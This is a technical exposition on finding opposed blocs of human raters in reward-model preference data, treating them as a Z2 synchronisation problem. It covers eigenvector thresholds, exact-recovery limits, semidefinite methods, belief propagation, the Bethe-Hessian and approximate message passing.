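Statisticians have studied almost the same table of labels since 1979, when Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model of people who answer the same questions with varying accuracy. In its simplest form, question k has a true answer t_k, which is +1 or −1, and worker i gives that answer with probability p_i, so the expected label is (2p_i − 1) t_k. If t_k is the sign of b_k and 2p_i − 1 = ε x_i, the expected label becomes x_i b_k in the simplest case of the bloc model, where every b_k is +ε or −ε. Members of the bloc with x_i = +1 then correspond to workers who are right with probability (1 + ε)/2, and members of the other bloc to workers who are wrong with the same probability.

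In *Dense Limit of the Dawid-Skene Model for Crowdsourcing*, Schmidt and Zdeborová (2018) call workers of the second kind "adversaries". The other terms also have counterparts.

| Crowd workers | Preference raters |
|---|---|
| True answer to a question | Response that bloc +1 favours |
| Worker who is usually right | Member of bloc +1 |
| Adversary, who is usually wrong | Member of bloc −1 |
| Spammer, who answers at random | Careless rater |
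| Quality of the crowd, q | Strength of the split, B |

The last row comes from *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011), which defines a crowd's quality q as the average of (2p_i − 1)². In the simplest case, q = ε² = B. A crowd in which half the workers are always right and half are always wrong has the highest possible quality, q = 1, because every answer is informative once you know which kind of worker gave it. Preference raters who are completely polarised also have q = 1.

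The same mathematics applies to rater blocs, but the results have to be interpreted differently. A crowdsourcing firm wants the true answers and measures workers' reliability mainly to get them. A developer looking for blocs wants to know which raters belong to which bloc, and neither bloc is wrong. Karger and colleagues decide which side is right by assuming that workers are right more often than not on average, or by defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd agrees on. Two equal blocs have no majority, and if the blocs are unequal, the second definition counts the minority's preferences as errors.

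Crowdsourcing research also has a counterpart to blocs with a shared lean. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, consider honest advisers who try to report the truth and a "cartel" that aims at a different set of answers. The two groups have only a shared lean on questions where the cartel's target answers match the truth, and only a bloc contrast on the rest. The paper proves that the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix of the advisers' answers then combine two patterns. If the cartel's answers are unrelated to the truth, one eigenvector covers only the honest advisers and the other only the cartel. If the honest pattern is also the stronger one, weighting advisers by the leading eigenvector ignores the cartel. Parisi and colleagues count this as a strength, but if the cartel were instead a minority of raters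 with different tastes, the same weighting would exclude their preferences more thoroughly than a majority vote.

### How close anyone has come to using it

No published study appears to treat the raters behind a language model's reward model as a Z2 synchronisation problem. The nearest precedent, *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), applied the method of Parisi and colleagues to reward learning for simulated robots. In one experiment, 11 simulated raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and 4 wanted it to jump high. The leading eigenvector, computed from labels on 100 comparisons, separated the two groups, with the dividing line near 0. This worked without removing any shared lean, probably because the two goals still conflicted slightly and B was larger than A. After more training, the robot did well on both goals or badly on both, so the raters mostly agreed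 and the groups could no longer be told apart.

With 150 simulated raters, split 110 to 40, the early robot's behaviour again revealed two groups. Combining labels within each group reproduced the group's true preferences with an error of about 1% for the minority and none for the majority. But every simulated rater labelled every comparison, which almost never happens in human preference data. The simulated raters' errors were also independent by design, and it is doubtful that human raters' errors are.

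*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) starts from the same kind of table, with entries of +1, −1 and 0, and assumes several types of user who each follow a Bradley-Terry formula. For each user, the method calculates every item's wins minus its losses, then groups users with similar results. This greatly reduces the noise when the same items recur in many comparisons, as films or products do. It helps less with chatbot responses, which usually appear in only one or a few comparisons each.

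*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard clustering method to group human raters by agreement, then trains models on the groups' labels. It covers 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. But the number of groups is set in advance, usually from the smallest number of raters on any item. For example, the eleven raters of Nigerian Pidgin texts are split into three groups whether or not three blocs exist. The results can support the paper's finding that grouping helps prediction, but they are weak evidence of blocs.

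Work on reward models mostly uses other methods. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) clusters users while fitting a reward model to each cluster, and *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) gives all groups' reward models a common component, much as the bloc model adds a shared lean. The evidence for applying Z2 synchronisation to preference raters therefore comes from theorems about random matrices, networks and crowd workers, and from one experiment with simulated robots.

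### Readings that share labels

Some of those theorems fit the agreement matrix better than others. The textbook problem assumes that noise is independent across pairs of raters, but in the agreement matrix, rater 1's label on a comparison affects the entry for every pair that includes rater 1. If raters 1 and 2 agree on a comparison and raters 2 and 3 disagree, then raters 1 and 3 must disagree, so the third pair adds no information about that comparison even if the three raters chose independently.

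Suppose, for example, that 100 raters all label the same comparison by tossing a coin. The readings from the 4,950 pairs of raters will be perfectly consistent, dividing the raters into those who got heads and those who got tails. If the noise on each pair were independent, this consistency would be overwhelming evidence of two blocs, but here it arises only because all the readings come from the same 100 coin tosses.

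Each comparison divides the raters differently by accident, and over many comparisons these splits largely cancel. When every rater labels everything and comparisons far outnumber raters, the noise in the agreement matrix behaves much like that in the standard Z2 synchronisation model, where each pair of raters has independent noise. Otherwise, a calculation of how much noise still allows the blocs to be found has to start from the table of labels, with independent noise in each label.

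## The eigenvector estimator and its noise threshold

The method that sorted six raters also works for hundreds. Starting from the table of signed labels, it takes four steps.

1. Subtract each comparison's mean label from the labels on it. Leave the 0s of raters who did not see the comparison as they are.
2. For each pair of raters, multiply their centred labels on every comparison and add up the products. This gives the agreement matrix. Set its diagonal to 0.
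3. Find the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue by power iteration.
4. Put raters with positive scores in one bloc and raters with negative scores in the other.

Power iteration converges to the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest magnitude. In a noisy matrix, a negative eigenvalue can match the magnitude of the positive one whose eigenvector separates the blocs. Adding a large enough positive constant to every diagonal entry fixes this, because it raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The best dividing line between the blocs also depends on their relative sizes. With an 80:20 split, the centred values are proportional to 0.4 for the majority and −1.6 for the minority, so the best cut on that scale is nearer to −0.6 than to 0.

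### One signal in a matrix of noise

To find out how much noise the method tolerates, mathematicians study the spiked-matrix model:

Y = (λ/n) x xᵀ + W.

The entry of Y for raters i and j is (λ/n) x_i x_j plus noise W_ij, which is independent across pairs and has mean 0 and variance 1/n. This is the textbook Z2 problem in different units, with λ = √n/σ. Without noise, Y has a single non-zero eigenvalue, λ (the "spike"), and its eigenvector is the list of blocs. With many raters and no blocs, the histogram of eigenvalues is a semicircle from −2 to 2.

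The blocs are visible when λ > 1, even though the noise eigenvalues reach up to 2. This is because the noise raises the signal's eigenvalue from λ to λ + 1/λ, which is more than 2 for every λ above 1. At λ = 1.5, for example, the outlier is at 2.17. Below 1 there is no outlier, and the largest eigenvalue stays at 2. This change is called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* described it in 2005 for a related kind of random matrix.

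Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, give a short derivation. Let u be the list of blocs divided by √n, so that its squares add up to 1 and Y = λuuᵀ + W. If v is an eigenvector of Y with eigenvalue z, then

(z − W)v = λ(uᵀv)u.

So v is proportional to (z − W)⁻¹u. Substituting this back in gives a condition on z alone:

Σ u_k² / (z − w_k) = 1/λ,

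where w_1, …, w_n are the eigenvalues of the noise and u_k is the component of u along the k-th noise eigenvector. The blocs have nothing to do with the noise, so each u_k² is close to 1/n, and the left side is close to the average of 1/(z − w) over the semicircle. For z ≥ 2, that average is

(z − √(z² − 4)) / 2.

It equals 1 at z = 2 and falls towards 0 as z increases. The equation therefore has a solution above 2 only if 1/λ is less than 1, and that solution is z = λ + 1/λ.

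The same derivation shows how closely the eigenvector matches the blocs. Their squared correlation is 1 divided by λ² times the average of 1/(z − w)². At the outlier, this average is 1/(λ² − 1), so the squared correlation is

1 − 1/λ².

It falls to 0 as λ falls to 1, and for large n it stays at 0 below that.

Power iteration explains this formula more intuitively. Suppose the current scores have a mean square of 1 and a correlation q with the true blocs. If the noise is unrelated to these scores, rater i's next score is λq x_i plus noise of variance 1, so the new squared correlation is λ²q² / (λ²q² + 1). When q is small, each round multiplies q by about λ. A small correlation therefore shrinks towards zero if λ < 1, and if λ > 1 it grows until q² = 1 − 1/λ². This argument isn't rigorous, because every round reuses the same noise, but the exact derivation gives the same result.

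*Entrywise Eigenvector Analysis of Random Matrices with Low Expected Rank* (Abbe, Fan and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2015 proof that below the threshold, when λ < 1, every estimator's correlation with the true blocs vanishes as n grows. Above the threshold, message-passing methods can improve on the eigenvector estimator because they use the fact that every x_i is +1 or −1, which the eigenvector calculation doesn't.

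### How many raters end up in the wrong bloc

The correlation translates into an error rate. Scale the eigenvector so that its scores have a mean square of 1, and choose its sign to match the bloc names. A rater's score is then roughly q x_i plus normally distributed noise with variance 1 − q². The score has the wrong sign if the noise outweighs q, which happens with probability Φ(−q/√(1 − q²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With q² = 1 − 1/λ², this becomes

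Φ(−√(λ² − 1)).

For comparison, suppose the bloc of every rater except rater i were already known. The best evidence about rater i would be the sum of their agreements with the other raters, each multiplied by the other rater's bloc label, ±1. This sum has mean λx_i and variance 1, so the error rate would be Φ(−λ).

| λ | Position of the outlier | Squared correlation | Raters in the wrong bloc | Error rate if all other blocs were known |
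|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.002 | 0.09 | 37% | 15% |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 25% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Just above the threshold, the eigenvector has a much higher error rate than the informed guess, because most of the other raters' scores are unreliable too. As λ grows, the ratio of the two error rates falls towards 1.65.

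### From preference labels to λ

Suppose that every rater labels every comparison, that the blocs are equal in size and that there is no shared lean. The agreement matrix's entry for two raters is then a sum of m products, with mean mB x_i x_j. Each product is +1 or −1, so if the split is weak, the variance of the sum is close to m. Dividing the matrix by √(mn) brings the variance to 1/n, as in the spiked-matrix model, and turns the mean into B√(m/n) x_i x_j. Setting this equal to (λ/n) x_i x_j gives

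λ = B√(mn).

With a complete table, mn is the total number of labels. If 200 raters all label the same 200 comparisons, √(mn) is 200 and the threshold is B = 0.005. This corresponds to a bloc contrast of 0.07 on every comparison, so raters choose the response their bloc favours 53.5% of the time.

For a given table, halving B halves λ, and restoring it takes four times as many labels. Missing entries also reduce λ, and in most preference datasets most of the entries are missing.

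A shared lean helps slightly once the labels have been centred. If 95% of raters choose the same response, their labels vary little around the mean and add little noise. With a_k² = 0.25 and b_k² = 0.04 on every comparison, the variance of a label around its expected value averages 0.71 instead of 1, which makes λ about 40% larger than B√(mn). Unequal blocs reduce λ. An 80:20 split lowers the strength after centring to 0.64B, which multiplies λ by 0.64.

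### When comparisons don't outnumber raters

Because pairs of raters share labels, an exact calculation has to start from the table of labels, which has n rows, m columns and independent noise in each label. Instead of an eigenvector, such a table has a pair of singular vectors, one with a score for each rater and one with a score for each comparison. In each round of the repeated calculation, each comparison's score is first set to the sum of its labels weighted by the raters' scores, and each rater's score is then set to the sum of that rater's labels weighted by the comparisons' scores. The rater scores converge to the leading eigenvector of the agreement matrix with its diagonal left in. In a complete table the diagonal entries are nearly equal, so this is almost the same eigenvector as before.

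Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) solve this rectangular version in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. They scale the noise to variance 1/m and write θ for the size of the signal and c for n/m. For the label table, θ² = nB. An outlier appears when θ > c^(1/4), which means nB > √(n/m). Multiplying both sides by √(m/n) gives B√(mn) > 1, so the threshold is still λ = 1 whatever the shape of the table.

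The accuracy does change. Substituting θ² = λ√c into their formula gives a squared correlation between the rater scores and the true blocs of

(λ² − 1) / (λ² + λ√(n/m)),

and the share of raters in the wrong bloc becomes

Φ(−√((λ² − 1) / (1 + λ√(n/m)))).

When comparisons far outnumber raters, √(n/m) is close to 0 and both formulas reduce to the earlier ones. Otherwise accuracy suffers.

| λ | Four comparisons per rater | As many comparisons as raters | Four raters per comparison |
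|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 40% | 41% | 43% |
| 1.2 | 30% | 33% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| 2 | 11% | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 4% | 8% | 14% |

(The column headings compare the size of the pool with the length of the list. Every rater still labels every comparison.)

The total number of labels determines whether the method can find the blocs at all, while its accuracy in placing people depends on the shape of the table. A developer who can collect 40,000 labels could ask 400 people about 100 comparisons or 100 people about 400. With B = 0.01, λ is 2 in both cases, but the method misplaces 22% of the 400 people and 11% of the 100, because each person in the smaller pool provides four times as much evidence.

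*Spiked Singular Values and Vectors under Extreme Aspect Ratios* (Feldman, 2021) proves that the formulas remain valid when the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of raters. The rater scores then have a squared correlation of 1 − 1/λ² with the blocs, while the correlation of the comparison scores with the true contrasts falls to 0. A developer can therefore find out which bloc each rater belongs to without knowing which response each bloc favours in any particular comparison. With 200 raters, 20,000 comparisons and λ = 2, B is 0.001. By the rectangular formulas, about 6% of raters end up in the wrong bloc, but the comparison scores point to the wrong response in about 35% of comparisons. Knowing every rater's bloc would hardly reduce that 35%, because 200 labels per comparison are too few to measure a contrast of 0.03.

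Feldman's proof covers any independent and identically distributed noise without extremely heavy tails. Coin-toss labels meet these conditions exactly, and labels with weak contrasts nearly meet them. Independence is the more important requirement. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Rectangular Spiked Matrix Models with Rotationally Invariant Noise* (Chen, Skerk and colleagues, 2026) notes that correlated noise can change the spectrum substantially. Human raters' noise may well be correlated.

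### Detection, weak recovery and exact recovery

Detection means determining whether blocs exist without assigning raters to them, which may be all a developer needs. An outlier eigenvalue is one way to do it. Weak recovery means assigning raters to blocs better than chance, by a margin that does not vanish as the number of raters grows. Exact recovery means placing every rater correctly, up to swapping the bloc names. *Achieving the Bayes Error Rate in Synchronization and Block Models by SDP* (Fei and Chen, 2019) also defines partial recovery, where the share of errors must stay below a chosen limit. Partial recovery is the sensible goal for most purposes. Keeping errors to 10% requires λ of about 1.6 if comparisons far outnumber raters, and about 2.6 if there are as many comparisons as raters.

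With the eigenvector method, detection and weak recovery both become possible at λ = 1. Weaker splits still affect the data, and in the spiked-matrix model one could look for them by multiplying the three pairwise readings for each trio of raters and adding up the products. The blocs make these products positive on average, since x_i x_j · x_j x_k · x_i x_k is always 1. The expected total is λ³/6, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 regardless of the number of raters. At λ = 0.9 the expected total is only 0.12, so the sum gives a slight indication that blocs exist but is far too noisy to rely on.

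Exact recovery is much harder, because a larger pool offers more chances for a mistake. Even with all the other blocs known, each rater has a probability Φ(−λ) of appearing to belong to the wrong one. This is roughly e^(−λ²/2), so among n raters one expects about n e^(−λ²/2) such cases. The number vanishes for large n only if λ² exceeds 2 log n. The limit is therefore

λ = √(2 log n),

which is 3.3 for 200 raters, 3.7 for 1,000 and 5.3 for a million.

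Abbe and colleagues prove that the eigenvector method, with no clean-up afterwards, achieves exact recovery down to this limit. This was hard to prove because an eigenvector can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a few raters. They show that when λ is this large, the eigenvector is very close to the result of one round of power iteration started from the true blocs. Each rater's score is then almost the same weighted sum that someone who knew all the other raters' blocs would use.

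Abbe and colleagues also tested the limit by simulating readings for group sizes from 2 to 1,000 and 83 noise levels, with 100 runs for each combination. They counted the runs in which the signs of the eigenvector were right for everybody. The method almost always succeeded when the noise was below the theoretical limit and failed when it was above. The noise was independent and normally distributed, as in the theorem, so the simulations confirm that the theorem is useful for groups of realistic size but don't show whether it holds for human raters.

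The limit of 3.3 also assumes that comparisons far outnumber raters. In a table with 200 of each, the rectangular formula gives a rater's score a signal-to-noise ratio of √(λ − 1). This reaches √(2 log 200) only when λ is nearly 12. With 40,000 labels, B must then be about 0.06, twelve times the threshold for weak recovery. Exact recovery is therefore rarely realistic for preference data, but a developer who weights labels by bloc can usually tolerate a few misplaced raters.

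### Semidefinite and nonconvex methods

Two other families of methods reach the same limit for exact recovery. Both replace the search for the most probable split with an easier problem.

A semidefinite program gives each rater an arrow of length 1, in a space with as many dimensions as there are raters. The cosine of the angle between two arrows replaces x_i x_j, and ranges from −1 for opposite arrows to +1 for arrows that point the same way. The program finds the arrows that maximise the sum of all readings, each multiplied by the corresponding cosine. Computers can solve this problem efficiently because every local maximum is also a global maximum. If all the arrows lie on a single line, they give the best possible split. Bandeira and colleagues report that this happens, and that the split is the true one, with high probability whenever λ exceeds √(2 log n). The program can also detect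 whether opposed groups exist, since its maximum value, suitably scaled, is 2 for pure noise and rises above 2 once λ passes 1.

The disadvantage is that the program has to determine a cosine for each pair of raters, which means about 20,000 numbers for 200 raters and 5 billion for 100,000. Nonconvex methods reduce the computation by keeping the arrows in a space with few dimensions. In two dimensions, each rater's arrow has only one angle to adjust. But the search may stop at an arrangement that isn't the best one, because no small adjustment improves it.

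In 2016, Bandeira and colleagues gave the first guarantee against this in two dimensions, but for exact recovery it required λ to grow like the cube root of n. McRae and colleagues showed in 2024 that the search can get as close as desired to the optimal limit if the arrows have enough dimensions, with more dimensions needed closer to the limit. McRae (2026) proved in *Benign landscapes for synchronization on spheres via normalized Laplacian matrices* that two dimensions are enough all the way to the limit.

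If the eigenvector already reaches this limit with less computation, the main reason to use the other methods is robustness. Changing the readings in ways that ought to help, by raising some agreements within blocs and lowering some between them, can make the eigenvector less accurate. If twenty members of one bloc suddenly agree with each other on everything, their block of the matrix may produce the largest eigenvalue, and the eigenvector will then mostly separate those twenty from everyone else. Fei and Chen prove that the semidefinite program keeps its error guarantee under such changes. The guarantee also covers signals too weak for exact recovery, and its error rate is essentially the lowest that any method can achieve. According to McRae, nonconvex methods keep this kind of robustness with three or more dimensions but can lose it with two.

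Abbe and colleagues cite statistical physics calculations that predict the semidefinite program is somewhat more accurate than the eigenvector near λ = 1, but this advantage disappears at slightly higher signal strengths.

### Why the threshold is blurred for a few hundred raters

All of these thresholds apply in the limit of infinitely many raters. In a finite pool, the largest eigenvalue of pure noise varies near 2 from sample to sample, with fluctuations on the scale of n^(−2/3) that follow the Tracy-Widom distribution. For 200 raters, that scale is 0.03, and about one sample of pure noise in twenty has an eigenvalue above 2.03. The predicted position of the outlier is also 2.03 when λ is 1.18. At λ = 1.05, the outlier would be only 0.002 above 2, too close to distinguish from noise.

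For the rectangular table, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that the outlier also fluctuates, on the scale of n^(−1/2), which is 0.07 for 200 raters. At λ = 1.2 that scale is larger than the outlier's distance from the noise. Bloemendal and Virág (2011), in *Limits of Spiked Random Matrices II*, describe how near the threshold the distribution of the largest eigenvalue changes smoothly with the strength of the signal.

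The outlier's height above the edge is λ + 1/λ − 2 = (λ − 1)²/λ, which reaches the n^(−2/3) scale when λ − 1 is about n^(−1/3). For 200 raters, n^(−1/3) is 0.17, so the transition is blurred from roughly λ = 0.8 to 1.2. For 1,000 raters, the range is 0.9 to 1.1. Because the width shrinks as n^(−1/3), making the range ten times narrower takes a thousand times as many raters.

In a small pool, an assignment that appears right for slightly more than half the raters may also be no better than chance. Because the bloc names can be swapped, anyone who checks an assignment against the truth will use whichever naming fits better. A random assignment of 200 raters then appears to be right for about 53% of them.

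For the six raters in the worked example, the leading eigenvalue of the agreement matrix is 10.1, or 1.46 after dividing by √48. This is well inside the range from −2 to 2, and six people tossing coins would often produce a value as large. The signs of the eigenvector were still right for all six raters, so the absence of an outlying eigenvalue in a small pool does not prove that there are no blocs.

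A developer can estimate the noise range from the data instead of relying on the theoretical edge. One way is to shuffle the labels on each comparison among the raters who saw it, recompute the largest eigenvalue, and repeat this a few hundred times. Shuffling preserves the shared lean, the number of labels and the gaps in the table, but removes any tendency of particular raters to agree. If the original eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, some raters agree more consistently than chance would explain. They may not form two blocs, since a few raters who copy from one another could also produce a large eigenvalue.

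## Belief propagation and approximate message passing

The eigenvector method lets a rater's score be any number, although every rater's bloc is either +1 or −1. It also works best on a full table of labels, and preference tables are mostly empty. Belief propagation improves on it in both respects. It treats the table as a network in which each label links a rater to a comparison, and calculates probabilities by passing numbers along the links.

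### The update rule

The simplest case again has no shared lean and a bloc contrast of ε c_k on comparison k, where c_k is +1 if bloc +1 favours the first response and −1 if it favours the second. Knowing every c_k would let a developer work out each rater's bloc from that rater's labels, and knowing every rater's bloc would let them work out each c_k. Belief propagation starts with neither and alternates between estimating the blocs and estimating the c_k.

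Each link carries two messages, both between −1 and +1. The message u_i→k from rater i to comparison k is the expected value of x_i, judging by all of that rater's labels except the one on comparison k. A message of 0 means that both blocs are equally likely, and 0.5 means a 75% chance of bloc +1. The message v_k→i in the other direction is the expected value of c_k, judging by all the labels on comparison k except rater i's. The updates are

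v_k→i = tanh( Σ_j atanh(ε y_jk u_j→k) )

u_i→k = tanh( Σ_l atanh(ε y_il v_l→i) ).

The first sum runs over the other raters who labelled comparison k, and the second over the other comparisons that rater i labelled. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and atanh is its inverse. Both come from Bayes' rule. An expected value of u corresponds to log-odds of 2 atanh(u), independent pieces of evidence add on the log-odds scale, and tanh converts the total back to an expected value. The factor ε weakens the evidence because raters don't always choose what their bloc favours. At the end, the algorithm assigns rater i to a bloc by evaluating the second sum over all of that rater's comparisons.

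The rule extends to comparisons with a shared lean if a pooled reward model supplies a_k. The term ε y_il v_l→i is then divided by 1 + y_il a_l, and the other update changes in the same way. With a lean of 0.5, a label against the lean counts about three times as much as one that follows it. Labels that follow the lean are weaker evidence of a rater's bloc because people in both blocs often choose the better response.

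The probabilities are exact if the network has no loops. Karger and colleagues prove that in a very large random table with few labels per rater and per comparison, most nodes in the network have no loops within several steps of them. In MultiPref, however, an average pair of raters shares about three comparisons, so short loops occur throughout the network and belief propagation gives only an approximation.

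### A round with three raters

| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Let ε be 0.5. If all messages start at 0, they stay at 0, because the labels don't show which bloc is +1 and which is −1. These names are arbitrary, so we can put rater 1 in bloc +1 and set that rater's messages to 1.

Rater 1 chose the first response on comparison 1, so the message from comparison 1 to rater 2 is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The message from comparison 2 to rater 2 is −0.5. Rater 2 made the same choices as rater 1, so each comparison contributes 0.25 to rater 2's placement (0.5 × 1 × 0.5 for the first and 0.5 × −1 × −0.5 for the second). Combining them gives tanh(2 atanh(0.25)) = 0.47, which is a 74% chance that rater 2 belongs to bloc +1. The message from rater 2 to comparison 3 is therefore 0.47, which completes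 the first round.

In the second round, comparison 3 sends rater 3 a message of 0.24. Rater 3 disagreed with rater 2, so the result is −0.12, or a 56% chance that rater 3 is in bloc −1. Raters 1 and 3 share no comparison, but the algorithm still finds weak evidence that they belong to opposite blocs.

Rater 2's messages to comparisons 1 and 2 are only 0.25 because each leaves out the evidence that came from its recipient. Otherwise, comparison 1 would receive its own evidence back from rater 2, add it to what it already had and return the total, and comparison 3 would do the same. After one more round, rater 2's probability of belonging to bloc +1 would rise from 74% to 83% without any new labels.

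### When a faint signal grows

In a large table, the messages start out close to 0, where tanh and atanh leave numbers almost unchanged. Substituting one update into the other then gives

u_i→k ≈ ε² Σ_l Σ_j y_il y_jl u_j→l.

If every rater has r labels and every comparison has L, the double sum has (r − 1)(L − 1) terms. Suppose each message is a small multiple of the rater's true bloc plus independent noise. The product y_il y_jl has mean ε² x_i x_j, so each term adds a little in the direction of x_i, and one round multiplies the signal by ε⁴(r − 1)(L − 1). The noise partly cancels, so one round multiplies its standard deviation only by ε²√((r − 1)(L − 1)). The ratio of signal to noise therefore changes by a factor of ε²√((r − 1)(L − 1)) per round. Both the signal and this ratio grow if

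ε⁴ (r − 1)(L − 1) > 1.

This is the Kesten-Stigum condition, which comes from work on branching processes in the 1960s. *The Bethe-Hessian down to the Percolation Threshold* (Dong and McKenzie, 2026) explains it by comparing how fast signal and noise grow with distance. In a label table, there are ((r − 1)(L − 1))^t raters t rounds away, and the strength of each one's evidence is multiplied by ε^(2t). The combined signal is the product of these two quantities, while the noise grows only as the square root of the first. Distant raters therefore help above the threshold, but below it their noise overwhelms the signal.

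In a full table, r is m and L is n, so for large tables the condition becomes λ > 1. In a sparse table, ε²√((r − 1)(L − 1)) replaces λ. The −1s matter when each comparison has few labels. Leaving them out would overstate λ by about 15% with four labels per comparison and by about 41% with two.

Better algorithms probably can't get below this threshold when the two blocs are equal. *Spectral Thresholds in the Bipartite Stochastic Block Model* (Florescu and Perkins, 2015) proves that no algorithm can find the groups at or below the corresponding threshold in a closely related model, where the information is in whether a link is present rather than in its sign. Above that threshold, an efficient algorithm succeeds if one side of the network is much larger than the other.

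Karger and colleagues arrived at the same condition for crowd workers. Their algorithm uses the update rule above with ε = 1, which assumes that each worker is always right or always wrong. The atanh and tanh then cancel, and each message on the log-odds scale is a sum of signed messages. They prove that the algorithm works if q²(r − 1)(L − 1) > 1, where q is the quality of the crowd and equals ε² in the simplest case.

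Their theorem doesn't cover two equal blocs, however, because it assumes that workers are right more often than not on average. The number of rounds it requires goes to infinity as that advantage shrinks to zero.

Karger and colleagues simulated 1,000 tasks with q = 0.3 and r = L. The predicted threshold was 4.3 labels per task, and the algorithm began to beat majority voting at 5. Below the threshold, additional rounds made its answers worse. They also asked 28 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare colours in 50 tasks. They estimated q at 0.175, which puts the threshold at about 5 labels per task, but the algorithm only overtook majority voting at about 8.

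### Why the ordinary eigenvector fails on sparse tables

The eigenvector method can fail well above this threshold if some raters label far more than others. If each rater and each comparison has ten labels and ε = 0.5, then λ is about 2.3. In the agreement matrix, noise produces eigenvalues up to about 26, and the blocs produce one at about 32. If an additional rater labels 400 comparisons, each with nine other people, that rater's row has about 3,600 non-zero entries in a large pool. These entries alone create an eigenvalue of at least 60, so the leading eigenvector mostly describes that rater and the people who labelled the same comparisons.

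In power iteration, the busy rater's score spreads to thousands of others in one round and returns from all of them in the next, so it keeps reinforcing itself. The result is called localisation. Stephan and Zhu (2024), in *Community detection with the Bethe-Hessian*, point out that removing the busiest members of a network reduces localisation but discards much of the information. Very uneven workloads are common in crowdsourcing because, as Karger and colleagues note, a few eager workers will do an enormous number of tasks if nobody limits them.

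Florescu and Perkins study another form of localisation, which occurs when comparisons far outnumber raters. The diagonal of the agreement matrix contains each rater's number of labels. Chance variation in these numbers can outweigh the faint pattern in the rest of the matrix. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 1,000 raters and a million comparisons the method needs about 100 labels per rater if it keeps the diagonal and about 32 if it sets the diagonal to 0. The difference disappears if every rater labels the same number of comparisons, because a constant diagonal doesn't affect the eigenvectors.

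### The non-backtracking matrix and the Bethe-Hessian

Setting the diagonal to 0 doesn't help with the rater who labelled 400 comparisons. Belief propagation avoids that problem because each message leaves out the evidence that came from its recipient, so a score can't come straight back. The non-backtracking matrix applies the same rule in an eigenvector calculation. It has one row and one column for each direction of each link, and it connects two links only if one continues from the other without turning back. Multiplying by this matrix performs one round of belief propagation without tanh and atanh.

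*Spectral Detection in the Censored Block Model* (Saade and Lelarge, 2015) analyses this matrix for random networks in which each link is a noisy reading of whether two people belong to the same group. If people have α links on average, the noise eigenvalues lie in a disc of radius √α in the complex plane. When 75% of readings are correct, the groups produce an eigenvalue of α/2, which lies outside the disc when α exceeds 4. The paper proves that the corresponding eigenvector then sorts people better than chance. For a label table, the same reasoning gives a disc of radius ((r − 1)(L − 1))^(1/4) and a group eigenvalue of ε√((r − 1)(L − 1)), which lies outside the disc exactly when the Kesten-Stigum condition holds. With r = L = 10 and ε = 0.5, the radius is 3 and the group eigenvalue is 4.5.

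The non-backtracking matrix is large and not symmetric, which makes its eigenvectors slow to compute. The Bethe-Hessian is a smaller, symmetric alternative with one row per member of the network:

H = (t² − 1) I − t J + D.

J contains the signed readings, D is a diagonal matrix of each member's number of links, I is the identity matrix, and t is the radius of the noise disc. The signs of the eigenvector for a negative eigenvalue give the group assignment. A member with d links can lower an eigenvalue by about t√d, but D raises it by an amount proportional to d, so members with very many links produce harmless eigenvalues at the positive end of the spectrum. In simulations with 100,000 people, Saade and Lelarge found both matrices nearly as accurate as belief propagation, and the Bethe-Hessian seemed the better of the two.

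Proofs for the Bethe-Hessian came later, and they concern networks whose links carry no signs. Stephan and Zhu showed that if people have at least two links on average, the number of clearly negative eigenvalues gives the number of groups above the Kesten-Stigum threshold. They also showed that the matrix's eigenvectors sort people better than chance if the average number of links is large enough. In August 2026, Dong and McKenzie extended the counting result to any average above one. This is the lowest possible value, because sparser networks break into small fragments. Whether the eigenvectors also work throughout this range is still open. Both papers assume that every person has the same expected number of links, so they don't cover the rater with 400 labels.

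A rater-by-comparison table also has two kinds of members, raters and comparisons, and none of these theorems were proved for such a table. The closest application is matrix completion, which means filling in a table from a few of its entries. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015), a review by Lenka Zdeborová and Florent Krzakala, describes how the leading eigenvectors of a Bethe-Hessian can recover the hidden patterns in such a table. After a developer subtracts the shared lean, the labels are no longer exactly +1 or −1. *Spectral Inference Methods on Sparse Graphs* (2016), Alaa Saade's doctoral thesis, extends both matrices to links with other weights, but most of its argument isn't rigorous.

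### Approximate message passing

When every rater has many labels, leaving out one of them barely changes a message. Approximate message passing (AMP) therefore keeps a single number per rater and corrects for the omission afterwards. For the spiked matrix Y of the previous section, each round computes

h_i = λ Σ_j Y_ij m_j − λ² (1 − Q) m_i(old), and then m_i = tanh(h_i).

Here m_i is the current expected value of x_i, m_i(old) is its value in the previous round, and Q is the average of m_j² over all raters. The first term is a step of power iteration, and the second is the correction, or Onsager term. In the previous round, rater i's old value changed every other rater's h_j by λY_ij m_i(old), which changed m_j by that amount times the slope of tanh, 1 − m_j². The first term multiplies these changes by λY_ij again and adds them up. Since the squares of Y_ij in one row add up to about 1,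 the total echo is about λ²(1 − Q) m_i(old), which the correction subtracts.

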